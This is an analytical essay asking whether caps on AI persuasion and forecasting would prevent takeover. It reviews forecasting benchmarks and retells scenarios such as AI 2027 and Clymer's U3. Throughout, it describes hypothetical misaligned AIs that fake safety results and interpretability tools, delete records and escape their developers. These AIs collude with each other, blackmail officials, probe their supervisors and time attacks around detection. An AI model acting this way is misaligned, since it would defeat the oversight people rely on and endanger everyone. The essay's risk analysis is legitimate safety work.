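The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems yes-or-no questions about the future and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Its scoring starts from the average Brier score across all questions. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts this average into an index by subtracting its square root from 1 and multiplying the result by 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50.

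*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on an index derived from Brier scores, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The corresponding Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0967, 0.0973 and 0.138, so the AI trailed the superforecasters by 0.0006 and beat the public by about 0.04. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that later happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which is far from perfect foresight. The scores don't measure how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

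Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, without working in teams, while the AI systems are answering different questions now. It also objects that some models copied market prices from their prompts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters' index was 70.6 in March 2026 and has since fallen by 1.7 points, far more than the gap between them and the best AI, even though the institute had collected no new forecasts from them by July.

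Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner test by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

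The best AI systems and the best human teams are therefore about level, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a bot that is still improving would also be level with humans when it caught up, and a bot that copies market prices would end up near the human level whether or not there is a limit there. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the bots, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they still can't read some web pages that humans can, which suggests that they have room to improve.

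### Predicting a person, and choosing a plan

Most election forecasters read the same polls, but someone predicting a particular official may know things that nobody else does. An AI that drafts the official's letters and manages his schedule knows a great deal about him. Like better polling, such private information reduces the error that skill alone can't remove. A limit on forecasting elections from public information therefore implies little about how well an AI could predict the people it works for, an ability that forecasting tournaments do not measure.

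In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress in understanding people will be slow, because new social knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these as they like. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to extract useful knowledge from them. An AI could also run small experiments on its own supervisor, much as recruiters of spies test people with small favours. For example, it could ask for a harmless exception to a rule and note how the supervisor responds.

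Planning requires answers to "what if" questions, and AI seems to be weaker at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens, from causal forecasts, which estimate what difference the other event makes. Confusing the two could ruin a plot. Suppose that rulers who replace their palace guard are overthrown more often than other rulers because they replace it when they already fear a coup. A plotter who knew only about the correlation might wrongly conclude that he should get the guard replaced.

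About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. No study has measured the accuracy of causal forecasts, because nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

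A misaligned AI would care how soon a more capable system will replace it, but AI forecasters also do badly on this question. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a list of famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one.

These weaknesses concern plans that depend on how society reacts. A plan to break into a computer network depends mostly on how software behaves, which an attacker can often test on a copy beforehand. Planning such an attack is closer to chess, where machines far surpass people. The ceiling claim therefore restricts a planner more when more steps of the plan depend on politics.

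### The argument from chaos

Some researchers have gone beyond the ceiling claim and argued that superior intelligence would bring little advantage in long-range strategy generally. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They observe that the further ahead one looks, the less a sophisticated model gains over a simple one. An advanced weather model is far better than a rule of thumb for tomorrow, but can hardly improve on the seasonal average for a day next year. They expect economics and politics to behave similarly, so an AI's advantage should be greatest in short tasks. People can use AI systems for these tasks without giving those systems any long-term goals. An AI with long-term ambitions would then face humans who had equally good help with everything short-term,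 and its skill at long-term planning would add little.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger's article for the research group AI Impacts, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), uses the example of a ball bouncing off round pins. If each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after twelve bounces. Better measurement helps little. If errors double every week, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten weeks, however intelligent the forecaster.

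The premise that politics is hard to foresee has good support, some of it from people who worry about takeover. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and finds that its technical forecasts held up but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nobody has measured how fast forecasting errors grow in politics, though, and the rate must vary enormously. The result of a close election may depend on one bad week, while a ministry's budget procedure may stay the same for thirty years. Someone plotting to seize power can look for the stable parts of politics. ForecastBench doesn't yet show how far ahead forecasting skill remains useful, because most of its resolved questions had short horizons.

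Barak and Edelman are probably also right that a forecaster's advantage shrinks as the forecasts look further ahead. However, a planner may be able to use a small short-term advantage repeatedly. A start-up founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That is nearly sixteen doublings, none of which required predicting events seven months ahead. This is an anecdote from someone with a product to sell, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it. Still, it illustrates how a planner who can only predict a short way ahead could become rich.

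The argument has a more serious gap, which is that steering a system does not require predicting it far ahead. Nobody can predict the twelfth bounce of a pinball, but a good player can keep the ball in play for a long time by hitting it whenever it comes near the flippers. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz making a similar point, that to be certain where people will be tomorrow, one has to make them be there. Chaos ruins a plot that needs twenty events to happen in order, but it also prevents defenders from foreseeing where an attack will come from.

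Short-term AI assistance would make up the difference only if defenders have it in place, and can trust it, when they need it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people already handle tasks that are too fast for them, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, by automating the fast parts and supervising the rest. This works when engineers know in advance what the fast parts will be, which is harder against an opponent who looks for situations they overlooked.

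### Waiting for an opening

The chaos argument therefore succeeds against one takeover scenario, in which an AI sets off a long chain of events whose outcome it alone foresees. But history suggests that seizing power sometimes doesn't require such foresight. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that older people like himself might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months, and by November Lenin was governing Russia. His forecast was poor, but he had an organisation and recognised an opening when it came. The same was true of many other exiles, who are mostly forgotten because they failed.

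Some invented numbers illustrate how much it can help to recognise an opening. Suppose that an attempt in an ordinary month has a 1% chance of success, but that in one month out of fifty, at random, a crisis raises the chance to 60%. A plotter who must fix the date years ahead has about a 2% chance of success. A plotter who can wait up to five years and strike in the first crisis has a 70% chance of getting one, and so a 42% chance of success. Neither plotter can predict a crisis, so the second one's advantage comes from being able to wait and notice when one has started.

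AI ought to be good at noticing openings. De Neufville considers speed its main advantage as a forecaster. It can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and for one question the bot he works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An AI could watch for openings in thousands of places, prepare several plans, drop the ones that circumstances ruled out, and revise the rest faster than a committee could.

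Waiting is risky, however. If the developers have a 5% chance of replacing the AI in any month, the patient plotter's chance of success falls from 42% to 17%. The plotter must also recognize a real opening. De Neufville reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and an AI that mistook an ordinary month for a crisis would have only a 1% chance of success. Poor calibration, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a minor limitation, could therefore determine whether a plotter who chooses when to strike succeeds.

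### Ten attempts

An AI with poor odds on any one route could also try several, without needing to know in advance which would work. If it made ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

Independence is a strong assumption. Several routes may fail for the same reason, such as the AI being unable to get enough computing power outside its developer's control, or every route relying on a forged identity that banks have learned to spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle defeats every route, and that each route has a 20% chance of success otherwise. Each attempt still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 45%.

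The defenders may also learn from the first failed attempt. They might discover the AI and shut it down, which ends the campaign. Or they might not identify the attacker but still make the next attempt harder by freezing accounts, revoking access and closing the route the attacker used. The table shows the effect of each assumption.

| Assumption about ten attempts, each with an initial 10% chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
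|---|---|
| All independent | 65% |
| Even chance of a common obstacle that defeats them all | 45% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 19% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign | 18% |
| All three problems together | 13% |

With all three problems, ten attempts are barely better than one. The numbers are invented, but they show that the value of repeated attempts depends mostly on what happens after a failure. If an attacker starts all ten at once, the defenders have no time to learn, and its chance of success returns to 45% even with a possible common obstacle. But simultaneous attempts require more money, computing power and accomplices, and ten sets of preparations are easier to discover than one. Defenders may also learn little from failures that look like ordinary software faults, because a company that sees a dozen strange errors from its AI systems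 every week may not recognise one more as a failed attempt.

Good detection also makes judgement more valuable to the attacker. Suppose one of the ten routes has an 80% chance of success and each of the others about 2%, so that the average is again about 10%. If detection limits the AI to one attempt, it succeeds about 10% of the time when it can't tell the routes apart and 80% of the time when it can identify the best one. The ceiling claim would help the defenders if picking the best route meant forecasting how parliament and the army will respond to a crisis, but it would be irrelevant if the task were to find which of ten computer systems has the worst flaw.

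### Foresight under the two caps

Speed helps an AI persuader even within a single conversation, but extra copies of an AI forecaster evidently can't add much to a single forecast. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and that much larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse. Extra copies can make many more forecasts, though, so the caps differ mainly in how many people and places the AI can watch at once, and how often it can revise its expectations.

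| Use of foresight | Skill cap | Total cap |
|---|---|---|
| Steering politics through a long chain of planned events | Lost | Lost |
| Knowing better than expert teams how an election or war will end | Lost | Lost |
| Watching thousands of officials and firms for an opening | Kept | Reduced to what a human team could cover |
| Revising many plans within minutes | Kept | Mostly lost |
| Preparing fallback plans and waiting for a good moment | Kept | Kept |
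| Finding flaws in software | Kept | Kept |

The table applies both caps to predicting individuals and to political planning, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. Their wording suggests that the caps cover only public events, in which case an AI under either cap could still predict its supervisors' behavior better than any human colleague could. Even if the total cap covers all three, it leaves the AI with the foresight of a well-equipped intelligence service. Human plotters have overthrown many governments with less foresight than that, but they have never overthrown all governments at once.

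## Takeover by an AI that people choose to trust

The most widely discussed takeover scenario is the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, people in authority keep giving an AI more power until it controls every government without having overthrown any of them, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the other ending, which splits from the first in October 2027, people slow AI development and stay in charge. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats only the race ending as realistic. MIRI has long warned of extinction from AI, but the response gives one author's opinions, not the institute's.

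The two leading AI companies, both fictional, are OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, with DeepCent about two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, and OpenBrain's safety researchers have some evidence of this, but not proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes that read the model's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

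### From a committee vote to extinction

The committee votes 6–4 to continue. Executives and less worried researchers argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would hand the lead to China. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring. Agent-4 does not lobby anyone. The AI Futures Project adds in its summary of the scenario that the people making this decision stand to lose a lot of power if the research slows down. In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The outcome changes from extinction to survival because two members vote differently, and AI persuasion plays no part in either result.

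Agent-4 then designs its successor. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 builds it to make the world safe for Agent-4. The two projects look so alike that Agent-4 can do most of the work openly. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while the company has about ten human alignment researchers, assisted by an older model whose judgement they can't rely on. When the researchers ask for explanations, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing ones. The safety team sends more memos, which the company ignores. The MIRI piece treats this as entirely believable and predicts that the warnings will stay ambiguous enough for people in power to get used to them. At this stage, Agent-4 needs technical ability and secrecy, but hardly any persuasion.

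In the next chapter, "Superhuman Politicking", Agent-5 reads the company's messages and email, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it is far better at office politics than any group of humans. In practice, it mostly controls what the committee sees, by preventing alarming evidence from appearing and quickly producing reassuring evidence. Their example, in a footnote, is a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reads a model's thoughts from its internal workings. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the committee isn't hard to persuade, since it had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

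The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy and leaves the monitoring system in place. But Agent-5 designed much of that system, and an obsolete model does most of the monitoring because it is cheap to run.

China, now three months behind and frightened by its own safety experts' warnings, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Agent-5 has encouraged the leaders' confidence by promising a decisive victory, but humans make the case to the President, who already wants to win.

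In December of the AI 2027 scenario, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5, which appears on video as a charismatic person. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day, and those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it. Agent-5 tilts its advice, trades favours between officials and perhaps blackmails one when it is extremely sure it can get away with it. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

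OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) correctly shows that it would refuse malicious requests. The economy booms, displaced workers get generous payments, and people who predicted disaster are mocked. DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones where an AI plans the factories and regulations do not apply, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

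In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It is supposed to serve everyone but serves the two misaligned AIs. Its factories spread until the only land left is where people live. In 2030, with governments and media under its influence and trillions of dollars at stake, it easily gets permission to expand there. A few months later, it infects most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

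The table shows the results of applying the removal test to these steps under two caps. The skill cap limits the AI to expert skill but lets it keep its speed and copies. The total cap limits it to no more influence than a well-equipped human team would have.

| Step | What the AI mainly needs | Skill cap | Total cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee keeps using Agent-4 | Inconclusive evidence, human fear of China | Survives | Survives |
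| Agent-4 designs Agent-5 | Research ability, secrecy | Survives | Survives |
| Agent-5 wins the committee's trust | Fake test results, a committee hoping for good news | Survives | Probably survives |
| United States rejects the pause | Leaders who think they are winning | Survives | Survives |
| Agent-5 advises most senior officials | Excellent advice, many copies | Survives | Doubtful |
| Public release | Popular products, a correct safety case | Survives | Mostly survives |
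| Arms build-up and robot economy | An arms race, investors, engineering skill | Survives | Probably survives |
| Treaty and Consensus-1 | Collusion between AIs, designs humans can't check | Survives | Probably survives |
| Use of force | Weapons and robots | Survives | Survives |

The total cap weakens the scenario most in December 2027, when Agent-5 spends hours a day with nearly every senior official and uses what it learns from each of them to advise the others. No lobbying firm could do that. With its influence limited to a human team's, Agent-5 might still win over the few dozen people who matter most, such as the President, the top generals and OpenBrain's executives. But many more officials would not depend on it, and any of them could order an independent check of the interpretability tool.

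### Could a lobbyist have done it?

In an appendix called "Superpersuasion", AI 2027 says it is "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything. The appendix says this might be possible, but the scenario leaves it out because it is uncertain whether it would work on a typical person. Agent-5 instead does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, extremely well. The appendix adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

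Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, takes much the same view in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He reports that the team argued about whether to include superpersuasion, which he describes as a step or a few beyond Steve Jobs, and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible". He thinks that it would speed things up, because an AI could use it before it had any robots, but that ruling it out wouldn't change the scenario much. He lists political skill among the reasons governments would support the AI's factories, but he also expects their support because a country growing at 25% a year could not risk falling behind a rival growing at 50%.

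The lobbyist claim roughly fits Agent-5's conversations, but it is wrong about almost everything else Agent-5 does. A tobacco lobbyist can commission a friendly study, but he can't run the laboratory where the regulator tests cigarettes. He also has to compete with other lobbyists, and the officials he visits can do their jobs without him. Strategy is the least convincing item on the list. A typical lobbyist who blackmailed officials would eventually choose the wrong one and be exposed, and a single exposure could end Agent-5's influence.

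The claim leaves out two ways of getting people to cooperate other than persuasion. *Persuasion* changes someone's mind through what the persuader says, without changing the evidence. *Deception about evidence* changes the test results, logs or reports from which the person would have learned the truth. It works on careful people who distrust rhetoric, perhaps especially well, because they rely on the test results. *Usefulness* leads people to follow advice because the advice keeps working.

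Limiting how much an AI may write to its overseers would weaken its persuasion, but a forged test result would do as much damage as before. To guard against forgery, overseers need measurements that the AI had no part in producing. Usefulness is harder to defend against, because nothing improper has to happen until late in the scenario. A senator who takes Agent-5's advice wins votes and passes bills, so she is acting in her own interest, at least for the next year or two. The ceiling claim, by contrast, is about persuading people to act against their interests. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* similarly argues that people wrongly imagine persuasion as a salesman's pitch. Trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, and the main question is whether they notice when something is off and care enough to investigate.

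Even a modest bias in Agent-5 would matter, because it advises the minister, his rivals, the army and the company that is supposed to supervise it. If all of them received advice with the same bias, the officials would have nobody to compare it with. One objection is that rulers have always had useful advisers with agendas of their own, such as generals who exaggerate military threats and economists with political biases, and this has not destroyed democracies. But those advisers are biased in different directions, so a minister can play one off against another.

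Agent-5's critics lose mainly because it behaves well. They predict disasters that do not happen, and their evidence is circumstantial. AI 2027 does mention that suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5. This is persuasion in the strict sense, and it goes well beyond anything tested so far, since the conversations in the largest experiments lasted about 15 minutes. But these people have little power by then, and the story would work even if they stayed suspicious.

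The case that superhuman persuasion matters is stronger for the steps taken together than for any single step. After Agent-5 exists, people who might still stop it must go along with it at least six times: they widen its autonomy, reject China's offer, let it advise the government, bring it into the military, waive regulations for its factories and accept the treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with a lobbyist's skill has an 80% chance of getting its way each time and a superhuman persuader has a 95% chance. If the decisions are independent, the first has a 26% chance of getting all six and the second has a 74% chance. Removing superhuman persuasion can therefore leave every step likely enough to pass the removal test while making the whole story much less likely.

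If the lobbyist can try once more after each refusal, its chance of getting all six decisions rises sharply to 78%. But some refusals would be hard to reverse. A President who had signed the pause treaty with China, for example, could not easily have gone back to racing. Fear of China also influences most of the decisions, so an AI that gets the first two will probably find the others easier to get.

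The response that MIRI published gives persuasion a larger role. Its author expects models like Agent-5 to use superpersuasion in 2028 to enlist as many people as possible, especially leaders, and expects much of the public to regard an AI as a close friend or romantic partner. But in his version it is probably too late to stop the AIs by then. Models like Agent-4 have already escaped from their data centres and arranged retaliation in case anyone shuts them down, and humans fail to coordinate against them.

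### A slight edge and several candidates

Some people argue that an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans, because humans such as Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler have already seized whole countries. On this view, an AI could choose an ambitious person and help him do the same. It could back several people at once, abandon those who got nowhere and put its effort into the rest, so it would not have to choose well at first.

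On this view, the heads of AI companies are the obvious first targets, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are inclined to think well of what they built. An AI that won one of them over would gain a company whose chatbots talk to close to a billion people and whose models write software used almost everywhere. It could slip spyware into that software. In a more modest version, a likeable AI gains the loyalty of a few talented professionals and coordinates them. Five people with different skills who each trust the AI could work together without first learning to trust one another.

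Sceptics reply that people compete for power much as they compete for money in a financial market, so someone has usually taken the easy opportunities already. They add that an attacker can take over a computer instantly, but societies adapt, because people notice when something strange is happening and push back. Defenders answer that this competition has repeatedly failed in times of crisis, and that AI is likely to cause new crises, for instance through mass unemployment.

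An AI that planned to eventually do without people would need only enough control to get its factories built. This weakens another objection, that even dictators have never had complete control because they must bargain with generals, officials and party factions. Stalin still had enough control to get an atomic bomb built.

The strongest objection is that the successful dictators were lucky. The reply is that an AI could wait for a lucky opportunity as long as Lenin did, and that most dictators were unusually open about wanting power and pursued it with great ingenuity. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance. Since such ambition is rare in the general population and common among dictators, the reply goes, it must have helped. This is a fair inference, but it shows only that few people become dictators without such ambition. Nobody has counted the thousands of others who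 had it and failed.

Backing several candidates would make up for some of this bad luck. But candidates in the same country would compete with each other, and any one of them might reveal who was helping him. A candidate might also stop obeying the AI. The German conservatives who made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 expected to control him, and within two years he had absolute power. An AI might control its candidate more reliably by remaining indispensable to him, but then it would again be relying more on usefulness than on persuasion.

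None of these historical figures had superhuman persuasive ability, so the ceiling claim does not rule out this route to power, even under the total cap. But the odds for any one candidate remain about as poor as they have always been. The argument also depends on what the AI can do after it wins. An AI that could persuade anyone but couldn't run mines and power stations would still need people. It would have to convince them that alignment was solved and get them to build robots, as in the race ending.

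### Whether rivals cancel the advantage

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has no honest competitor, which several critics see as the scenario's weak point. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that doom by superpersuasion is "far from a slam-dunk". He argues that people facing a superintelligent persuader should have the help of a slightly weaker AI that runs on their own device and works for them. Since everything important in the scenario happens within one election cycle, only the people making the decisions would need such a helper, and many of them already consult several AIs.

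Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By the time a university or small company might have managed it, Agent-5 could sabotage the effort, for instance through regulation. In the discussion that followed, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that withholds defences. OpenBrain could ask both the AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thinks people would disagree about which omissions were suspicious. He argues that the public can't agree on whether an AI company is behaving badly or just differently from how they would like, and that OpenBrain's employees would have the same disagreement about Agent-5.

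Buterin's proposal is considerably more promising if the ceiling claim is true. If no AI can argue much better than the best humans, a helper six months behind the leading AI can match its arguments. The helper may still fail to recognise a forged test result, because forgery depends on technical skill, which the claim does not cover.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines Agent-4 with close competitors. Three American companies are within a month of each other, and one of them, Elaris Labs, aligns its model, Elara-3. AI persuasion plays a larger role in this scenario than in *AI 2027*. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 grows surer that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has deleted the most incriminating records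 and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous but conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down.

Inside the United States, then, an honest rival, Elara-3, more or less cancels Agent-4's advantage. The author's explanation is that "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do". It also helps that the government gives Elara-3 most of the computing power. In China, the same test results have the opposite effect, because Chinese experts hear from Elara-3 only through their own model, Deep-1, which they ask to help interpret the results and which is secretly allied with Agent-4.

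Agent-4 has also prepared for the shutdown by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It then contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It falsely tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and it warns that countries without an advanced AI will soon be powerless, which is a reasonable fear. Washington threatens sanctions and offers to share 15% of US AI computing power, but more than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the offer and begin using Agent-4 cautiously. Meanwhile, Agent-4 helps criminal groups so that governments will want its help against crime.

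A competent human diplomat could have made this appeal, and Agent-4 needs only some of the leaders to accept. It works because it offers them something they want, which a rival can't cancel with better arguments. Elara-3 has more success advising its own side. After Iran bombs an American company's data centre, it persuades the US government to respond with restraint and make a deal. This prevents the world war that the plans of Agent-4 and its Chinese ally depend on. They had estimated their chance of takeover at only 10%. In the end, the AIs divide up space, and humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of everything else.

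This relatively good outcome depends on one company having aligned its model, and the author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team. If all the competing companies' models were misaligned, competition between them might not protect anyone. Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the discussion of Buterin's essay, expects such AIs to cooperate against humans and share the gains, as Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart do in *AI 2027*.

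### Stopping the story earlier

Narayanan and Kapoor's other arguments count much more heavily against the race ending than their claim that persuasion has a limit. They rely on audits and limits on access, and they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

Limits on access would take effect before the committee votes. By September 2027, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity while using it to design its successor. Under the rule of least privilege, a system under suspicion would have neither job. The same rule would have kept Agent-5 from later designing the system that monitors it. Independent audits could prevent the next step, when Agent-5 wins the committee's trust, but only if the auditors brought their own tools, because the fake interpretability tool passes every test. Slower adoption would matter most in December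 2027, when senior officials come to depend on a model that is only weeks old, and in 2028, when the armed forces take humans out of the loop.

The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI to make any such list of limits irrelevant. Slow adoption in hospitals and ministries also would not slow adoption at the company that builds the AI. In the project's scenario, OpenBrain already depends on Agent-5 by the time the AI first meets a senator. Alexander concludes that, if AI develops this fast, safety will depend mostly on a few company insiders. Those insiders can waive the rule of least privilege when they believe that a rival is two months behind.

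The answer is weaker for the robot economy, which depends on thousands of suppliers, builders and local officials. Alexander compares building it to Willow Run, a Ford plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the US government asked for it. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent planners could make a similar transition in about one year, and Alexander admits he is sceptical. If the transition took ten years, the AI would need human workers, and would have to keep its fake evidence from being exposed, for that whole time.

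## Takeover through speed, copies, hacking and force

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people hand power to an AI one decision at a time. In other scenarios, the AI escapes from its developer's control, makes money, hires or tricks the people it needs, and eventually uses force. Persuasion ought to matter less in these scenarios because people don't have to agree to give the AI power.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a version of this argument in 2022 that needs no superhuman abilities at all. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he accepts that an AI with something like Bostrom's superpowers could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. But he thinks that AIs no more capable than skilled humans could do it too, because there would be so many of them. His argument has five premises:

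1. Someone builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training this AI takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can run hundreds of millions of copies almost at once.
3. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and do research that makes each copy cheaper to run, so their number may grow into the billions.
4. The AIs want to disempower humanity and coordinate with each other to do it.
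5. Some of them obtain property and servers that humans can't shut down, and from there they build up weapons, robots and human allies until they can win.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise without arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans consistently design AIs that fit it, and he leaves the reason for other essays. Someone who doubts that AIs would all turn on humanity together could therefore accept the rest of his argument.

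Karnofsky's assumption of human-level ability works as a removal test, and it is stricter than the ceiling claim requires. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limit on persuasion and forecasting, whereas Karnofsky limits every ability and leaves the AIs an advantage only in throughput. His argument therefore holds under the skill cap by design. The total cap weakens it little, because most of the copies would be doing research, trading or hacking rather than talking to people.

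### Counting the copies

Karnofsky adapts two figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years,

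or 300 million copies for one year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

The result is very sensitive to both figures. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using that estimate would reduce the number of copies to 30 million if nothing else changed. Oddly, a training run that uses more compute implies more copies. If researchers learned to train human-level AI with 10^27 operations, the same division would give only about 300,000 copies. The developer might still run many more, but the number would then depend on how much hardware it owned and would be hard to estimate from the training run.

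Kokotajlo and colleagues also arrive at 300,000 copies for Agent-4 in September 2027, but each thinks about 50 times as fast as a human. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power, estimates that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each were as efficient as a human brain. Forethought also multiplies by five because an AI can work around the clock all year. The table applies the same multiplier to all three estimates.

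| Estimate | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, about 2036 | 300 million | 1 | 1.5 billion |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 75 million |
| Forethought, 2030 | 1–10 billion | 1 | 5–50 billion |

The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest, so no single figure is reliable. Even the lowest far exceeds the size of any human conspiracy. But a workforce's output may grow more slowly than its size. In *AI 2027*, an earlier model called Agent-3 does the work of 50,000 of the world's best programmers, each sped up 30 times, but this makes research on algorithms only four times faster. Agent-4 contributes much more, but is limited by the computing power available for experiments.

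### Two stories of force

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) describes how such an AI might win. Clymer, a safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and expects progress to be slower. In it, an AI called U3 improves itself inside a company called OpenEye and fills the company's data centres with malware, which lets it fake the result of every safety experiment. U3 then lets a foreign spy steal a copy, and within months it is running in several countries' data centres and on the open internet. It spends everything it earns from remote jobs, trading and scams on computing power, until it has the equivalent of 10,000 H100 AI chips.

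U3 decides it can't wait for presidents and chief executives to put it in charge of armies and companies. It founds biotechnology companies whose employees develop a weapon while thinking they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It uses forged messages and blackmailed officials to convince the United States that China is about to invade Taiwan, and China that the United States is about to strike its AI supply chains. A forged order in a commander's voice then starts a war. U3 next releases an engineered pandemic and offers governments vaccines in return for surrender. It fights the governments that refuse, operating from hidden bases with the help of criminals and cult leaders it protected in advance. 3% of humanity survives.

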